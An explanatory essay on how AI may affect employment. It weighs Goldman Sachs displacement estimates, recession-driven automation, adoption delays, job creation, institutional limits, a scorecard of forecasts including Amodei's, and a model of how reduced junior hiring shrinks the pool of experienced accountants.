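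Displacing 9% of workers would not raise unemployment by 9 points, because most of them would find other jobs. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs puts the total at 15 million people over ten years, or about 125,000 a month. The effect on unemployment depends on how long they are out of work:

extra unemployed people = people displaced each month × months each spends looking for work

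If displaced workers take six months to find a new job, AI would add 750,000 people to unemployment, or about 0.4% of the labour force. Briggs expects the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. But even this would require displacement to speed up a lot. Goldman currently estimates that AI reduces employment by only about 11,000 jobs a month, although that is a net figure, so the number of people displaced could be higher.

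### Why a recession might bring layoffs

Briggs doesn't expect the losses to come evenly. He thinks companies will wait for a recession, an argument that has four premises:

1. AI can do work that companies still pay people to do.
2. Companies put off replacing those people while business is good.
3. A recession makes them go ahead.
4. They don't rehire when demand recovers.

His main evidence is the history of routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Their share of American employment held steady while the economy grew, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never returned to its earlier level.

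Economists have several explanations for this pattern. A factory that stops work to install new machines loses fewer sales when orders are low, and staff may see layoffs as fairer when the company is in trouble. Recessions also close the least efficient firms. Rabensteiner and Guschanski review these mechanisms and the American research behind them in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?* (2025). In the best-known study, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that losses of routine jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2017 clustered around recessions, both nationally and within states.

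Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more in the metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit hardest, especially for routine office jobs. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Areas and firms that raised their requirements more also invested more, which suggests that companies reorganised around new technology and weren't just being choosy while many people needed work. But advertisements don't show how many routine jobs disappeared.

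Evidence from other countries is much less favourable to the argument. Rabensteiner and Guschanski studied 15 Western European countries and found that annual growth in routine employment was about 2 percentage points higher in industries that the 2008 recession hit badly than in those it hit mildly. The badly hit industries also cut their investment in information technology, probably because they were short of money and unsure about future demand.

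In *Jobless recoveries*, Graetz and Michaels examined 71 recoveries in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, they found no sign that new technology had slowed the recovery of employment. They suggest that American firms may adopt technology differently, but that longer unemployment benefits could also explain part of the American pattern.

The recession argument is therefore more convincing for the United States than as a general rule. Rabensteiner and Guschanski found that routine jobs declined faster where labour regulation was lighter, and American employers can dismiss people fairly easily. AI may also need less up-front investment than factory machinery, so a shortage of money might not delay its adoption as much. Still, the American evidence covers only a few recessions. The 2020 recession is a poor guide because the pandemic hit jobs that people couldn't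 do from home, while most AI-exposed jobs can be done from home.

### How much a recession could add

Goldman's estimates suggest that an ordinary recession would increase AI's effect only moderately. A 1% productivity gain from technology normally raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for about two years. When unemployment is already rising, the effect is 0.1 to 0.2 points larger. If AI raised productivity by 1.5% a year, a recession would therefore increase AI's effect on unemployment by 0.15 to 0.3 points.

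A much larger rise in unemployment would require companies to do several years' worth of automation in one year. Three years' worth, a productivity gain of 4.5%, would raise unemployment by about 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points, at 0.4 to 0.6 points for each 1% gain. The main uncertainty is whether a recession would make companies adopt AI that much faster or make them postpone it, as European companies did with new technology after 2008.

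Briggs also examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, including proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by almost 60% among photo processors. It fell by about another 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Some of that extra loss would probably have happened without the technology, since most occupations lose jobs in a recession. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had strongly affected them, so their losses are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for office work in general.

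These occupations shrank mainly because more people left or lost their jobs. Separation rates rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 points, while hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Since 2022, young workers in AI-exposed jobs have instead seen hiring fall without a comparable rise in separations. AI may affect jobs differently than earlier technologies did, displacement may have hardly begun, or much of the fall in hiring may have another cause.

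A recession would be the main test of this argument, but Goldman doesn't forecast one for 2027, Lichtenberg reports. The bank expects another year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement starts to have a larger effect.

### Slow adoption and faster AI agents

AI's effect could also grow without a recession, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with computers. Brookings notes that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to show up in economic data. On this view, the small effects of 2026 don't indicate what will happen once companies have changed how they work.

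Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher interviewed by Goldman Sachs, says the delay occurs because AI must be able to do a task, have access to the information it needs, and cost less than a person. A medical assistant that answers patients' questions, for example, needs their private records, so a clinic can't start using it right away. Large companies tend to automate first because they can spread the cost over more work. Automating some small tasks may never be worthwhile.

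The history of computers suggests that job losses from AI could be delayed, but not necessarily that they would be large. Thompson notes that companies automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that computers could in theory have done. When the economic gains from computers appeared in the late 1990s, American unemployment was low and falling. A slow transition also gives workers more time to change occupation. Thompson compares AI to a rising tide, which people can see coming, though he warns that it could rise fast.

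AI agents might shorten the delay. To use computers, companies had to put paper records into databases and train staff. An agent can often work with the documents and software a company already has. Agents are also improving quickly. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task agents can complete has doubled every three months since 2024. If that continues, an agent that can manage a one-hour task today will manage a 16-hour task in a year.

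But those estimates count a task as one the agent can do if it succeeds half the time, and most employers need a much higher success rate. Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles 98 of every 100 claims correctly. If nobody can tell which two are wrong, someone has to check all 100. But if the agent can flag the ten claims most likely to be wrong, and these include both mistakes, only those ten need checking, and one person can do the work of ten. Better reliability could therefore cause a sudden drop in the number of staff needed, even after years of little change.

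The economist Daron Acemoglu, also interviewed by Goldman Sachs, thinks most large employers are still waiting for reliable, ready-made AI applications. He makes an exception for programming, where models are already capable and users know how to check the output. He expects AI to cause net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years, with customer service and back-office staff most at risk. Over 10 to 15 years he expects larger losses if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers, and he considers robots the biggest unknown.

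### New jobs and rising demand

The oldest argument against lasting job losses is that technology creates new work. About 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, according to Goldman Sachs. Briggs adds that the economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5% increase in job creation would add another 1.5 million a year, about as many as he expects AI to displace.

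That would more than double the usual net gain of a million jobs, even though it sounds like a small change. The new jobs would also have to appear at about the same time as the losses. Acemoglu objects that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction. The 1940 comparison can't settle the dispute because it covers more than 80 years, and many people could spend years out of work in that time.

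Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a more basic objection in a June 2026 essay. He argued that large, long-lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). When software took over typing, typists could move to other office work. If AI can do that other work too, including whatever new tasks companies invent, workers can no longer make that kind of move. The objection is serious, but it depends on AI becoming both better and cheaper than people at nearly all such work. We can't tell from today's small effects on employment whether that will happen.

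Rising demand can also offset job losses, as it may for programmers. In Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt*, the economist Elsie Peng finds that employment is rising in occupations where AI mainly helps workers and falling where it can replace them. The losses are slightly larger than the gains, so rising demand hasn't yet offset all of them.

An occupation can gain jobs while its pay falls. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose most valuable skill was knowing the way. Satellite navigation let many more people drive for a living, and competition lowered their pay. Spell-checkers took over the simplest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with better pay. People who lose jobs to technology tend to move into more routine work, according to Fortune (2026), and those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 build up less wealth. AI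 could therefore do lasting harm to some workers even if total employment recovers.

A rebound in hiring would be the clearest sign that demand is catching up, and there are early hints of one. The Ramp customers that spent the most on AI grew, and Ahn and Carollo saw signs that hiring of workers highly exposed to AI was recovering in early 2026. But companies could expand by hiring experienced staff, so beginners might not benefit.

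### Limits set by people and organisations

Even if AI could do most office work, companies might take a long time to let it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread only as fast as human institutions change. Narayanan also argues that as AI takes over core tasks, people spend more time supervising and checking it.

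With Rishi Bommasani, they developed the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, programmers should feel the effects well before managers do, because a computer can test code but not a decision about which product to launch.

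Managers may also want to keep their staff. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. Regulation and public scepticism could also keep AI's effect on jobs manageable, as in a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek that Cameron describes.

These limits give good reason to expect job losses to be delayed, but less reason to think jobs are permanently safe. A manager can keep unneeded staff only while the company can afford them, and a new competitor can start with a smaller team. Habits that protect jobs in good years could end in a recession. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Rogelberg that a recession would be AI's next big test in the labour market for much the same reason.

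### The record of Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Amodei forecast that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. The forecast could still come true, but there is little sign of it so far. Unemployment is 4.0%, and employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT's release.

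The labour force is about 170.5 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean about 10.2 million more unemployed people than now. If displaced workers took six months to find work, AI would have to displace 1.7 million people a month to reach that level, slightly more than American employers now lay off for all reasons. If they took two years, 425,000 a month would be enough. The forecast therefore depends as much on a shortage of new jobs as on the speed of automation.

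In May 2026 Amodei sounded more optimistic, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". In an essay the next month, he again warned of lasting job losses. These views are compatible if people's share of the work stays valuable for some years before AI takes it over too. In the essay he also proposed wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid work, and tax breaks for companies that keep staff.

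Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, expects no clear AI-driven rise in overall unemployment until at least mid-2027, according to 中财网's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026). But he says the longer term is uncertain if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the American job market, which Jassem covered in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026). A loss of one in five over four years would be about 6.4 million of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counted, roughly nine times the fall since April 2023. But a scenario describes what could happen under certain assumptions and isn't a prediction.

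| Forecast | Period | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: 10% to 20% unemployment | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Unemployment is 4.0% |
| Acemoglu, 2026: net job losses below 2% to 4% | Five years | No clear national loss yet |
| McCrory, July 2026: no clear rise in unemployment from AI | At least a year | Right so far |
| Briggs, October 2026: AI displaces up to 9% of workers | About ten years | Far below the average pace required |
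| Goldman's outlook, November 2026: few layoffs in 2027, more displacement later | 2027 and after | Too early to judge |

Goldman's forecasts are easier to check than most because they give a size and a rough timetable. The bank expects a larger effect after 2027. If unemployment stays low and hiring in jobs exposed to AI recovers by 2029, that forecast will have been wrong, unless the bank has moved the date again by then.

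### How fewer junior hires lead to fewer experienced workers

A fall in junior hiring can have lasting effects even if layoffs never rise. Suppose a country's accounting firms hire 1,000 graduates a year. After five years as juniors, 200 of each year's intake leave the profession and the other 800 become experienced accountants, who work for another 25 years and then retire.

From 2023 to 2027 the firms hire only 750 graduates a year because AI does some of the junior work. The same proportion stay, so 600 of each year's hires become experienced accountants, instead of 800. In 2028 hiring returns to normal.

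| End of year | Juniors | Accountants with 5 to 10 years' experience | All experienced accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 2027 | 3,750 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 2032 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 2037 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 19,000 |

Nobody loses a job, and for the first five years the number of experienced accountants doesn't change. By 2032 the total has fallen by only 5%, but the group firms would choose their new managers from is a quarter smaller. The gap then moves up the age range and doesn't close until the 2050s, when the small intakes retire. If the firms had kept hiring low for ten years, the profession would eventually have lost 10% of its experienced members.

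An individual firm has little reason to keep training beginners, because training is expensive and a competitor can hire them away afterwards. Each firm can save money by hiring fewer juniors and planning to recruit experienced staff later, but if every firm does this, there will be too few experienced people to recruit.

If accounting firms hire fewer graduates now, the result could be a shortage of experienced accountants later rather than a shortage of jobs. Rising pay for people with about five to ten years' experience would be a sign of such a shortage. Firms could respond by training people faster or recruiting from other professions, and some of the graduates who missed out might enter late. But if AI also becomes able to do experienced accountants' work, firms may not need the people they didn't hire, and the early cut in hiring would then have been the start of a much larger loss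 of jobs.

If the young people missing from exposed occupations never entered them, the employment gap in the American payroll data should start to appear among workers in their late twenties from about 2027, when people who were 22 in 2023 turn 26. If they only started later, employment in that older group should hold steady.
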